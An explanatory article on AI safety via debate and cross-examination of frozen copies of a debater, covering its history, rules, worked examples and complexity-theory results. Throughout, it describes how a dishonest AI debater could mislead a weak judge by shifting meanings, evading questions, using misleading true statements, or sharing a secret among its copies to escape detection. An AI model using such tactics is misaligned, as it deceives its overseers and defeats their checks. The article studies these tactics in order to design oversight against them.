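# Cross-Examination in AI Debate: Questioning Earlier Copies of a Debater

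## Debate as a check on AI answers, and the problem of shifting meanings

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge weaker than either of them picks the winner. Cross-examination, a later addition, lets a debater question saved copies of its opponent that know nothing of the later argument, and show the answers to the judge. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from changing what an earlier statement meant. In a formal model, cross-examination also widens the range of problems a weak judge can settle, from a class called PSPACE to one called NEXP, which theorists believe is larger.

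Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 and worked out cross-examination in late 2019. The method is still under development. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, ranks debate among the most promising ways to check AI answers but says every version so far is insufficient in some way.

### Why people cannot simply grade the answers

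Developers often train AI systems to produce outputs that people rate highly. This depends on the raters being able to recognize a good output. In *Writeup*, a 2020 report on the OpenAI work, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. When the layperson cannot tell whether an answer is right, the physicist earns nothing extra for being right, so the payment scheme rewards lazy and wrong answers that read well.

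Something like this has already happened with machines. Barnes and colleagues mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human rater. Some tasks give a rater hardly anything to look at. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the method, gives the examples of an agent working in a computer-security environment and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

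Asking an expert to explain its answer is of limited help, because the explanation comes from the same expert. Researchers call this arrangement, in which one expert advises a weaker judge, consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the adviser had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Judges, both people and language models, were less accurate with such an adviser than with two debaters. When people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Obscuring evidence is harder when a second expert has an interest in exposing the first.

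### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system improves by competing against itself. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate, because training has favoured opening answers that survive attack.

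Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

In the running example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists every consideration for and against each place. Alice loses if she abandons Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints,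 and a debate follows one path through it. If both players are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is better by counting the score at the end of one game.

The first experiment used images instead of language. Irving and colleagues trained a small classifier, the judge, to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater tried to make the judge guess right, and the dishonest debater tried to make it guess wrong. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, provided the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could adapt its answer during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4%. The gap was wider with four pixels,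 at 85.2% against 59.7%. The experiment is weak evidence about arguments between people, because the debaters could only reveal real pixels and the judge was a program. But it does show how much a dishonest debater gains from not having to commit to one answer, an advantage that cross-examination was later designed to remove.

Irving and colleagues list many of the proposal's weaknesses. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Many real judgements also weigh several weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. Training a system to be convincing also sounds much like training it to deceive. They reply that the original game forces nobody to lie, since both debaters may defend the same answer, and that each debater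 benefits from exposing the other's deception. Whether this is enough depends on the judge, who must at least be able to settle the small dispute at the end of the debate.

### What a weak judge can decide

To see how far the method could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program and put no limit on the debaters' abilities. They could then answer the question precisely using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

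A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number. Five classes of yes-or-no problems matter here.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a program can solve in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
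| NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Does some choice of true and false values make this logical formula true? |
| PSPACE | Problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns? |
| EXP | Problems that a program can solve in exponential time | Does this program stop within 2ⁿ steps? |
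| NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time | A short program describes a network of 2ⁿ points. Can three colours cover it so that no two linked points match? |

Each class contains all those above it. Theorists expect each step down the table to add new problems, but no one has proved this even for the first step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity about recent mathematical results from AI.

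Now let the judge be a polynomial-time program H. If H answers the question q alone, it can handle problems in P. If one debater may first offer a piece of evidence x, H can handle NP, because x can be the short proof. Add an opponent. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and Alice wins only if she has an x that survives every y Bob could choose. Each further move adds another layer of "there is a move such that, whatever the reply". When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the condition for Alice to win is

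∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A standard theorem says that every problem in PSPACE has this form, for a suitable H. So if the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has one to anything Alice does. The judge never needs to understand the moves in between. It only has to check the end of the game.

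Ordinary debate also can't solve problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, for a reason that Barnes and colleagues give in a footnote. The judge can read only a polynomial amount of text, so a program with polynomial memory can work out who would win. It writes down one possible transcript, runs the judge on it, notes the verdict, then erases the last move and tries another, keeping only the best result found so far for each turn. The search can take exponential time because there are exponentially many transcripts, but it never stores more than one transcript and a few notes.

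The search can pick the best move separately in every branch because each debater sees all the earlier moves and can adapt to them. If a debater had to give the same answer in many branches, the search would have to store that answer between branches, and the memory bound would no longer follow.

### Narrowing a dispute by recursion

The theorem guarantees that a suitable game exists, but the game may not look much like an argument. Recursion makes it resemble one. In a recursive debate, the debaters narrow the dispute round by round to a single sub-claim, and the verdict on that sub-claim decides the whole debate.

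Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Checking one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which gives the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after n rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and test that number for primality. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes 30 rounds.

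The same halving settles disputes over a long computation. Alice gives the machine's state at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about one step. Irving and colleagues point out that the steps must be deterministic. If they are random, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. The machine's state must also be short enough to write out in full.

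Recent work has reduced the judge's workload much further. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every elementary step of the judge's own check, and Bob names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three values, which total about 23 bits if the check takes a million steps. The paper uses the term "cross-examination" for this too, although it does not involve questioning a copy of a debater.

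### When a claim changes its meaning

Counting primes suits recursion because "the number of primes between a and b" means the same thing to Alice, Bob and the judge throughout the debate. Statements in ordinary language have less stable meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that recursion brought out this problem when they had people debate physics puzzles in arguments of at most 250 characters.

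The trouble has a simple structure. A dishonest debater wants to establish Y and argues in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

A dishonest debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that X implies Y (step 2), but X has two readings. Under X1 it is true but does not imply Y, and under X2 it implies Y but is false. The argument is bad because no single reading supports both steps, but the honest debater has to choose one step to challenge. If the honest debater challenges step 1, the dishonest debater says that X meant X1, and the judge finds that X1 is true. If the honest debater challenges step 2, the dishonest debater says that X meant X2, which does imply Y.

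Suppose a debater argues that patients on a certain drug need no monitoring because the drug is safe. "Safe" might mean safe at the usual dose under a doctor's supervision, which is true but gives no reason to stop monitoring. It might also mean safe at any dose for anyone, which would be a reason but is false. When asked to defend the drug's safety, the debater cites the trials at the usual dose. When asked why safety makes monitoring unnecessary, the debater says that a drug with no harmful dose needs no monitoring. Each defence is sound by itself, and once the debate recurses on one half of the argument, the other half is no longer open to challenge. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte and bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

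Asking which meaning the debater intended works when there are two readings, as Barnes and colleagues grant, but it fails when the concept takes more text to pin down than the judge can read. If a concept has a thousand details that could each go either way, and the debate has room for twenty questions, 980 details are still open after twenty answers. The dishonest debater can fill them in after learning which step is under attack. The same problem appears in exact form in the long computation. If a full description of the machine's state is longer than the whole transcript, the debaters can only describe the midpoint loosely. Exponentially many versions of the midpoint may then fit the first half of the computation, and exponentially many others the second half, with none that fits both. The honest debater then can't find out which half to challenge by asking any practical number of questions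 in the open debate.

Other responses run into the same shortage of space. The honest debater can try to explain to the judge that the claim now means something different from what it meant in the earlier step. That takes up scarce text and is hard for a judge to follow, and Barnes and colleagues found that it did not work reliably. The judge also cannot rule against anyone who speaks vaguely, since an honest debater with 250 characters will be vague too.

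The 2020 write-up proposes a remedy inspired by a conversation with Chelsea Voss. The question goes to a copy of the debater from the moment it asserted X, which does not know which step the honest debater will challenge. If the copy settles on one reading, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that reading. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

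## How to run a debate with questions to earlier copies

In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues published a full set of debate rules that included this idea. They wrote the rules for people arguing about physics puzzles and hoped to train AI systems with similar ones later. Most of the rules concern recursion, meaning what each side writes, what it may dispute and when the judge steps in. Questioning a frozen copy is one kind of move in that structure.

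### A round of debate

Each round starts with a claim and an objection to it, which can simply be a rival answer. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. The round then goes as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument for their side at the same time. An argument consists of two to four claims. Together with the claim or objection that it supports, it may take up 250 characters, or about 40 words.
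2. Both debaters then write objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time. They may object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together, and may raise as many objections as fit into 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection is prepared to stake the whole debate on it.
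4. One of the challenged objections goes forward to a new round, together with the claim that it attacks. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
5. The rounds stop when no challenged objection remains or when the debate reaches its depth limit, a maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides the debate, a step that Barnes and colleagues call arbitration.

The judge gets the text of every round but rules only on the last one, deciding whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than alone. If it is, the debater who raised the objection wins the whole debate. The earlier rounds explain what the words in the last one refer to. Each round's two arguments and two sets of objections total at most 1,000 characters, so ten rounds fill no more than three or four printed pages.

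Both sides have the same duties because of how dishonest debaters argued in earlier trials. They broke the problem down in a misleading way, then filled in the parts with claims that were individually true. Honest debaters who could only criticize such a case did badly against it. The 2020 rules therefore require both sides to build a case and let both attack the other's. The two sides also write at the same time, so neither gains from speaking first or last.

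The rules do not specify who picks the objection in step 4. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick in their trials, to test the method under unfavourable conditions.

They were less sure how the judge should interpret a debate that ends early because the debaters conceded every objection. They told the judge to assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have held up, and that nobody had an obvious objection to the remaining claims. They also explained why this is probably wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time. Suppose it raises one that would succeed 20% of the time, and the honest debater would still have a 90% chance of winning the debate after conceding it. Contesting the objection in a new round would give the honest debater only an 80% chance, so it concedes,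 and the judge treats a weak objection as a good one.

### Questioning a frozen copy

Instead of writing an argument, a debater may cross-examine its opponent. The debater picks one of the opponent's earlier claims, objections or cross-examination answers and writes a question of at most 200 characters. The system running the debate restores a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text, and the copy answers in at most 200 characters. The debater can ask the same question a moderate number of times (Barnes and colleagues suggest ten) and choose which answer to show. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of the argument, with a note of who was questioned.

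Making a frozen copy of a debater is easy with a language model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same throughout the debate. All its information about the debate is in its context, the text it receives as input. To make the copy, a program deletes everything in the context after the statement being questioned and adds the new question at the end.

For example, a debater might argue that patients need no monitoring because a drug is safe, and several rounds later the honest debater might want to know what "safe" meant. The program cuts the text off just after that argument and asks this earlier copy of the debater whether the drug is safe at the usual dose or at any dose. The copy has to answer without knowing whether the honest debater went on to challenge the drug's safety or the step from safety to no monitoring. If the debater reasoned privately before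 making the argument, that reasoning should stay in the context, since it was part of the debater's state at the time. To ask again, the program returns to the same cut-off point and has the model generate a new answer. Repeating the question is useful only if the model chooses its words with some randomness.

Beth Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that being able to save copies of a debater was one of the things that made debate look much more promising to her. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team had to find substitutes when people played the debaters.

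The copy to be questioned is best taken from just after the statement, when it has made the statement but knows nothing of what followed. A copy from later in the debate may know which step is under attack and can fit its answer to that. If the copy is taken from before the statement, it might have gone on to say something else. In effect, this rule defines the meaning of a statement as whatever its author would have said it meant at the time.

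Most of the questioning takes place outside the judge's view, mainly to save the judge's time. One exchange can run to 400 characters, which is longer than the argument it replaces, and ten would take as much reading as four ordinary rounds. The honest debater can use the hidden exchanges to decide where to attack, even if it never shows one to the judge.

Debaters repeat a question to catch an opponent that has not settled on one meaning. Suppose the opponent's copies answer "usual dose" 70% of the time and "any dose" 30% of the time. If the honest debater asks ten times, the chance that all the answers agree is below 3%, so it will almost certainly get both answers and can show the one that conflicts with what its opponent is saying now. If the copies give a different answer only 10% of the time, asking ten times will still catch one about 65% of the time. An honest debater's copies can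 also make mistakes, and later researchers had to address how much weight a judge should give one odd answer.

In the 2020 rules, the opponent asks the questions. The two debaters are copies of the same model, so Barnes and colleagues assume that each knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer a given question. The honest debater can therefore go straight to a question that the other will have trouble answering, which a judge who does not understand the subject would struggle to do. The assumption may not hold exactly, because two copies with the same knowledge can still spend their effort on different things.

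In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) formally define cross-examination more broadly, letting both debaters and the judge question copies of either debater, as long as the copies cannot communicate. The judge can also look up selected parts of the transcript instead of reading all of it. Letting the judge ask questions makes more sense here because this judge is a program whose instructions specify its questions. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either running several copies or, with fewer resources, asking the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed. A copy with no messages can still answer a question about a fixed computation, but a copy asked what it meant by "safe" needs the text up to that word.

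### What the judge assumes

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses, however good the rest of its case is. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge may take it as true. The judge's task is then to detect a lie, which can be much easier than weighing two arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

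A contradiction under cross-examination is so damaging because the judge assumes that one of the debaters is perfectly honest. If a debater gives two incompatible accounts of its own claim, the judge can conclude that the other debater is the honest one. Without this assumption, the judge might treat the changed answer as one mark against a debater whose case was otherwise strong.

Both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, however the judge rules between two liars. They admit that those rulings may matter in training. A system that starts out dishonest improves by small steps, and the judge may not reliably reward it for lying somewhat less than before. It might then never learn to be fully honest, even though full honesty would win.

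### Commit or contradict

Questioning a frozen copy reverses the order of moves, so the dishonest debater has to say what its claim means before the honest debater chooses which of the argument's two steps to attack. If the dishonest debater's copies always give the same meaning, it is committed to that meaning, and the honest debater attacks the step that fails under it. If the copies give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

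Frozen copies also help with concepts that take too much text to pin down, because nobody has to ask about every open detail. The honest debater could ask about any of them, so the dishonest debater needs a consistent set of answers from the start. If the honest debater can predict those answers, it only has to ask about the detail on which the argument fails. Barnes and colleagues call their own version of this reasoning "hand-wavy", though they also support it with an argument about exponentially long computations.

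A debater can also use this move to get its opponent to commit to claims before the main argument starts, or to take a position on a question it would otherwise avoid. Any claims that both debaters accept before the main argument can then serve as common ground.

The obvious way for a dishonest debater to evade cross-examination is to give answers too vague to commit it to anything or contradict anything. For example, when asked whether claim C is true, the copy might reply that C is framed in the wrong way and is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues respond that a debater needs specific claims to make its case. If its copy would not endorse C, the debater cannot rely on C later, because the honest debater can show that answer to the judge. Barnes and colleagues think some dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

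Their response is somewhat convincing when the argument depends on a claim the debater has to state. It is less convincing when the debater can leave the judge to draw the false conclusion, since no copy has to endorse something nobody said. One of the later rule changes deals with that case.

### Example: how many primes are there up to 20?

The first of the two published examples is a three-round debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says there are nine.

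| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

In round 2 the dishonest debater has to find five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first count is right, but the second relies on the ambiguous word "between", which may or may not include 5.

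If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, as the dishonest debater says. But then 5 is counted in both ranges, so three plus two overcounts the primes up to 10. If "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the two counts can be added, but the upper range contains only one prime, 7. A dishonest debater that can wait for the attack before choosing a meaning will include 5 when defending the count and exclude it when defending the sum.

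Before raising its objections, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under this definition the ranges fit together, so the count of two must be wrong. The honest debater objects to the count, and the dispute moves to round 3, where the honest debater shows the judge the question and answer to support its objection. No further objections remain, so the judge decides by checking the numbers from 6 to 10 and seeing that only 7 is prime.

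If the dishonest debater had said that the range included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected that the two claims do not add up to five primes, and the debate would have continued from that objection instead.

The example illustrates the procedure well but doesn't make a strong case for needing it. Only two readings matter, and the honest debater could have pointed out the ambiguity, or asked about it, in the open debate. Frozen copies matter more when a concept has many readings and the debaters dispute them several rounds later.

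### Example: the leaking iceberg

An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

The conclusion is false. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and letting the air out hardly changes the weight. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms, so it displaces 90 litres of water. While the bubble is intact, those 90 litres might consist of 60 litres of ice and 30 litres of air. When the air escapes and water replaces it, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. More ice is under water than before, but the displacement is still 90 litres, so the water level stays the same.

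So "the iceberg's displacement" increases if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but not if it means the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater uses the first meaning to defend the claim that the displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that the water spills over.

Barnes and colleagues found several more ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It might mean the space the ice takes up below the waterline, or the amount of water its weight pushes aside. "Weight" might mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the air's buoyancy. The displacement might even include displaced air as well as water. Whether a given sentence about the iceberg was true could depend on any of these distinctions.

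An honest debater can try to tell the judge that its opponent has switched meanings. The sentence Barnes and colleagues offer for this takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for an argument. The debater can instead use about 130 characters to ask the frozen copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume below the waterline of both the ice and the air, or of the ice alone. The debater's next step depends on the answer it gets most often.

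- The copy says it meant only the ice. The claim that the displacement increases is then true, so the honest debater attacks the next step. The water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the dishonest debater has said nothing about the total.
- The copy says it meant the ice and the air. The honest debater then attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. On this reading the air is part of the iceberg, and the air does not sink but escapes.
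- The copy refuses to answer, or says that neither description is right. The honest debater rephrases the question to meet whatever complaint the copy has made. If the copy still will not answer, the honest debater quotes it to the judge as evidence of evasion.

Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win reliably in the first two cases, but they only hope the approach works for evasive answers. The judge would have to distinguish a copy that is avoiding the question from one that has a fair objection to its wording, and an honest debater might well object to a phrase as ambiguous as this one.

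### Changes to the rules in December 2020

Ten months later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* kept cross-examination but changed several of the rules around it. Each debater now poses a few smaller questions and answers them, the opponent may offer better answers, and the two argue over which answer is better. Debaters used to argue about whether a claim was true, but some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king.

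Each round also includes a standing question about which answer to the main question is better, given all the questions and answers in that round. This question is for arguments in which every statement is correct but the overall impression is false. A debater might say, correctly, that a company started a new advertising campaign in January and that its sales rose in February, and let the judge conclude that the campaign worked. Cross-examination does little against such an argument, because the copies can stand by both statements without contradicting themselves. The honest debater can instead make the standing question the subject of the next round and explain there why the conclusion does not follow. The February rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, but the new rule ensures there is always a place to raise them.

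Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring for claims about probabilities. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The new rules use a score that measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. The dishonest debater then gains very little each time the claim is true and loses heavily the few times it is false, so on average it does worse than the honest one. A related rule covers answers that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false, so it can give A a 50% chance, and B no chance if A is true.

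The last change concerns who decides where the debate goes next. Letting the dishonest debater choose was a temporary measure, but picking a debater at random let a dishonest one repeat the same question whenever its turn came, so the debate might never reach a point the judge could settle. Under the December rules, a debater has to give up a small part of its score to continue the debate. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If one is willing, that debater chooses the next question, and if both are, the system picks one of them at random to choose. A dishonest debater therefore loses some of its score each time it repeats a question.

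## What the questions let a weak judge decide: from PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for adding cross-examination. They argue that questioning frozen copies of a debater extends the problems a judge can decide through debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be too long for anyone to read. A debater can commit to such a proof through its copies without writing it down, and the judge can look at any small part of it.

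### A frozen copy as a long table

Nothing later in the debate can affect a frozen copy's answers. Suppose for now that the copy also chooses its words without randomness. It then always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is a fixed function from questions to answers.

Any such function amounts to a table with one entry per question. The 2020 rules allow questions of 200 characters, and even with only the 26 letters and a space there are about 10²⁸⁶ strings of that length. No one writes this table out, but every entry is fixed once the debater makes its statement, and anyone can read an entry by asking a new copy that question.

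The judge has to put each question to a separate copy. Suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour a large network so that no two linked points match. If the judge asks one copy about both ends of a link, the copy can say "red" for one end and "blue" for the other, and it can do this for every link even if no valid colouring exists. Two separate copies cannot do this for every link, because the copy that gets a question about point 7 does not know whether the other copy has a question about point 12 or point 90, so its answer has to fit all the links of point 7 at once.

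### Checking a trillion cells by reading six

Complexity theorists have a standard way of writing a whole computation as a table. The computation runs on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a long tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the cell under its head, writes a new one, changes its state and moves the head one cell left or right. Each row of the table shows the tape at one step, and the row below shows it at the next. The table entry for the cell under the head also records the machine's state.

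Say a machine runs for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, on a tape of 2²⁰ cells. The table then has 2⁴⁰ cells, or about 1.1 trillion. A person checking one cell per second would need about 35,000 years.

Fortunately, any mistake in the table shows up in a small area. The head moves only one cell per step, so the contents of a cell depend only on the cell directly above and that cell's two neighbours. A table is a correct record of the machine saying "yes" if it meets these conditions:

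- The top row matches the machine's input.
- Every window of two rows by three columns is one that the machine's rules allow.
- The bottom left cell shows the machine accepting. (This assumes a machine that returns to the left end of its tape before it accepts.)

If the machine does not in fact accept, no table meets all the conditions. Alice and Bob can therefore settle the question as follows.

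1. Alice says that the machine accepts, and the system running the debate saves a copy of her at that moment.
2. Bob gives the address of a window that he says is faulty. The row number takes 20 bits and the column number another 20.
3. The judge works out the addresses of the six cells in the window and sends each to a separate copy of Alice.
4. The judge compares the six symbols with the list of allowed windows. If the window is not on the list, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

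Bob can also object to a cell in the top row or to the bottom left cell, and the judge then needs only one copy. The six addresses take up 240 bits, the same as 30 characters of ordinary text.

If Alice is right, her copies can give the contents of the real run, and Bob has no fault to point to. If she is wrong, the table has a fault whatever her copies answer, and Bob wins by pointing to it. The judge's work grows slowly with the size of the table. For a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps on as many cells, the table has about 10⁶⁰ cells, but the six addresses take only 1,200 bits.

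Copies take debate beyond PSPACE by letting Alice commit to a table too large for any transcript. Having Bob point to an error is not enough by itself. In the 2026 protocol in which Alice writes out every step of the judge's check and Bob names a faulty one, the judge also reads very little, but all those steps must be in the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, such debates decide exactly PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus some fixed extra information for each input length.

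### Majority answers as a commitment

Barnes and colleagues instead present the argument as a repair to the method of halving a long computation. That method fails when Alice can describe the midpoint only loosely.

A loose description does no harm in the first round. Suppose Alice says that a machine starting in state A reaches state C after 2ⁿ steps, and C is wrong. Bob can work out the midpoint that follows from A and the midpoint that would lead to C, then ask Alice for a bit where they differ. If her answer matches the midpoint that follows from A, the error is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half.

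After another round, Alice has only loosely described even the start and end of the disputed stretch, so Bob no longer has an exact state to reason from.

With cross-examination, Bob can question a copy of Alice from the start of the debate. Barnes and colleagues suppose that for every step k there is a particular state Sₖ, each bit of which this copy gives more than half the time. Bob knows the most common answers, so he can play as if Alice had published every Sₖ at the start. Each time, he picks a half that contains an incorrect step, until only one step is left. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

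Alice then has to state those bits. If she gives the values her copies would usually give, the judge can see that the step breaks the machine's rules. If she changes a bit, Bob asks copies of her from the start of the debate for the same bit. Each copy contradicts her with probability above one half, so if he asks ten, the chance that he has no contradiction to show is below one in a thousand.

So a debater's copies can make a commitment without being perfectly consistent. A bit has only two values, so one is more common unless the copies split exactly evenly. The majority answers form a table even if Alice never planned one.

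The game with windows can also handle random answers if Bob may have the judge ask 50 copies about the same cell, and wins when any two of them disagree. Suppose that for every cell of the faulty window, more than eleven out of twelve copies give the most common answer. Then the chance that all six copies, one for each cell, give the most common answers is above one half, and when they do, the judge sees the fault. Checking the window five times with new copies raises the chance of catching Alice to more than 96%. If some cell falls short of eleven out of twelve, the chance that 50 copies agree about it is under 2%. The extra check never makes an honest Alice lose, because her copies always give the same answers. This all depends on the copies making their random choices independently.

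### Adding the guesses

The machine in the 2020 write-up is deterministic, meaning that each step follows from the one before. Debates about such machines reach only EXP, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP. For a question in NEXP, the machine may also guess at each step, and the answer is "yes" if any sequence of guesses leads it to accept. These guesses serve as the exponentially long proof.

To reach NEXP, Alice has to commit to the guesses as well. One more column in the table records the guess for each step, and the judge asks a seventh copy for the guess that applies to the disputed window. If some sequence of guesses leads the machine to accept, Alice's copies can fill in the table without a fault. Otherwise, the table has a fault whatever guesses they choose.

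Colouring a network is a simpler example. A short program describes a network of 2⁴⁰ points, and Alice says that three colours are enough. Her copies hold a colour for every point, and these trillion colours are the proof. Bob names two linked points. The judge runs the program to confirm the link and asks two copies for the colours. Alice loses if the colours match or if a copy gives a fourth colour. A program can quickly turn any question in NEXP into one about colouring such a network, so a judge who can settle these colouring questions can settle every question in NEXP.

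Honest copies must also agree on which proof they are describing. Swapping red and blue in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, and there may be many more. If two honest copies picked different ones, they would appear to contradict each other. They can avoid this by following a rule fixed in advance, such as always using the first valid colouring in alphabetical order. Finding that colouring could take an exponentially long search, but the argument assumes the debaters have unlimited computing time.

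### What the opponent has to know

When Alice's claim is false, every possible table has a fault, but the fault may be in a different place in each. Bob can point to it only if he knows which table he is facing. The argument therefore depends on each debater knowing everything the other knows. If Alice's copies always answer a question the same way, Bob knows the answer, and if their answers vary, he knows how often each one comes up. He also needs enough computing power to use this knowledge, because otherwise he may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

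The assumption about knowledge fails if Alice's copies share a secret. This example, which is not from the write-up, shows why the assumption is necessary. Alice falsely claims that 2⁴⁰ + 1 parcels fit into 2⁴⁰ lockers with no more than one parcel in each. Her copies say which locker each parcel is in, and Bob wins if he names two parcels that they put in the same locker.

If the copies use no randomness, Bob can predict where they will put every parcel, and he names the pair at once. If each copy chooses its own random arrangement, two copies will almost certainly give different lockers for the same parcel, and Bob can show the contradiction. But Alice could privately pick a random number before making her claim. If all her copies use it to shuffle the parcels so that just one pair shares a locker, their answers will all agree with each other.

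Bob knows how Alice shuffles the parcels, but without the random number he cannot tell which of the roughly 6 × 10²³ possible pairs shares a locker. Asking the copies about individual parcels helps him very little, because their answers look random until he has asked about both parcels in the pair. After a billion questions, the chance that he has done so is about one in a million.

In this case Bob could tell the judge to count the parcels and the lockers. For many problems in NEXP, no one knows such a short argument for a "no" answer, so the honest debater can rely only on the fault.

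Language models could easily share a secret like this, because a debater's private reasoning stays in the context of its frozen copies. A random number written there would reach all of them. The obvious remedy is to let the opponent read that reasoning. In an online comment, Irving says that a debater should not be able to hide things from an opponent that can read its thoughts or its context, if the two models are similar. If one is very different or stronger, he expects it to find arguments that the other cannot defend against. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, also questions whether it is realistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful, and looks for ways to check a single model instead.

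Banning secrets creates a different difficulty. A debater wants its copies to agree with each other and still surprise the opponent, which is hard without a secret. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. Teammates cannot coordinate in secret, and a team loses if its members make different moves. A team that always plays rock will lose to paper, but if its members choose at random, they make the same move only a third of the time.

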